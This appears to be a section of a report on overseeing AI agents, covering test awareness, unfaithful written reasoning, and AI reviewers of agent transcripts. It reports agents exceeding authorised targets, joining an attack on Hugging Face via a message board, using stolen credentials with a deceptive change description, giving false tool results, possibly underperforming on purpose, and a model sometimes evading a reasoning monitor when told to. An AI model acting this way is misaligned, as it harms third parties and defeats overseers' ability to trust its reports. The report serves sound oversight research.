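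Ordinary training has the same side effect. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the share of tests in which a model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run meant to improve its abilities. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals for fake or suspicious content in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. This made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

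The 2026 figures are higher. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% when Astra could reason for longest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and said in OpenAI's system card that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model either way. Hobbhahn points out that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators cannot simply discard the samples that mention testing and trust the rest.

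OpenAI's most striking result for Astra needs the same caution. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test built after the Hugging Face attack, while Astra never did. The system card reports that Astra's reasoning in this test often considered whether the task was impossible on purpose. The improvement may still be real, since the replayed coding tasks also showed one, but a score of zero in this test does not mean that Astra would never go beyond its authorised target in ordinary use.

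A reassuring result can also be accurate and still miss something important. In an entry dated 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That same week, agents running Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Few people who read the finding would have expected the attack, although the finding concerned relative risk and the test that led to the attack ran with some safeguards switched off.

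Human organisations recognise tests too, though usually because someone planned to detect them or announced the date. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, and American factories can look up the days on which air monitors run. Models' awareness of tests seems to arise without anyone intending it. Hobbhahn reports that it increased during the training against deception even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned a test.

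Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, which rarely happens in factory inspections. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a target because it assumes no one can get hurt. AISI could not tell how far this explained Astra's conduct in its cyber tests. Dismissing such results would be unwise, though, because models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

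Measuring cars in normal use exposed Volkswagen, and the same method can be applied to agents. Developers already hold records of millions of real tasks and can compare agents' conduct in those tasks with their conduct in tests. Researchers can also remove an agent's suspicion that it is being tested and see what changes, which no inspector could do with a foreman.

### Written reasoning as evidence

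The log of an agent's actions often cannot show why it took them. A model that does badly in a safety test may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, and the wrong answers look the same either way. The model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal the reason. In the Hugging Face case, it showed what the commands alone could not, that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because they expected it to help the others on the board.

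An agent's written reasoning, like a witness statement, can be incomplete or wrong about the cause of its behavior. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question to see whether it changed the answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning often gave an explanation that seemed unrelated to the opinion. A monitor reading only that reasoning would conclude that the opinion had played no part.

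Astra's reasoning is also less informative than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared passages of equal length. Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI separately measured how well models can control their reasoning text by asking them to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule, such as writing only in lower-case letters. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with as much control as Astra could in principle write reasoning to suit its reader. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning should remain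 easier to monitor.

In response, OpenAI now monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, including in training, although it trusts the reasoning less than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls monitoring an additional layer of protection behind the model's own training, and says the company needs ways of auditing that go beyond written reasoning. A monitor that saw only actions did better on average with Astra than with Sol, partly because some of Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. An overseer should therefore compare the reasoning with the log of actions and investigate any disagreement.

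### AI reviewers of AI

METR's three investigators could not read the 1,300 transcripts on their own. If each contains two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, which is a conservative estimate for this set, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the six days, these agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free.

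The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages. METR says they were often unreliable and had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for false tool results missed several cases, including some by the agent that had started the message board, so the 7% figure is probably too low. Better instructions helped somewhat. METR believes a human researcher would have avoided most of the errors if given enough time, but nobody had the time.

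The AI reviewers were also lenient. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's software and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another AI reviewer to re-examine the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came from the other attackers.

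METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one. Since METR did not compare Sol with a reviewer from another developer, nobody knows whether Sol was lenient because the agents resembled it or because it tends to accept whatever account it reads.

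Still, AI reviewers work faster and check more actions than people can. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on a set of records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Because it can check every action before it happens, an imperfect AI reviewer may prevent more harm than an excellent human reviewer who checks two weeks later.

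Measuring a reviewer's errors requires reliable answers to compare its judgments with. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor had to judge whether Astra had asked for confirmation before acting. When staff read the apparent misses, they found that most were disagreements with the grader, for example about which file operation needed confirmation. In another test, the monitor wrongly flagged Sol because Sol's reasoning mentioned shortcuts that Sol had later undone.

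An overseer can reduce the risk of leniency by using a reviewer from a different developer and hiding which model produced the record. A second copy of the same reviewer would add little, because it would miss many of the same violations. Planting known violations, some with innocent descriptions, would show how many the reviewer misses. People should also check a random sample of what it has cleared. But reading the 59 transcripts needed to support a claim of "under 5%" would take nearly three working years, so the sample would have to consist of single actions. METR found that short extracts were hard to interpret without much of the surrounding text.
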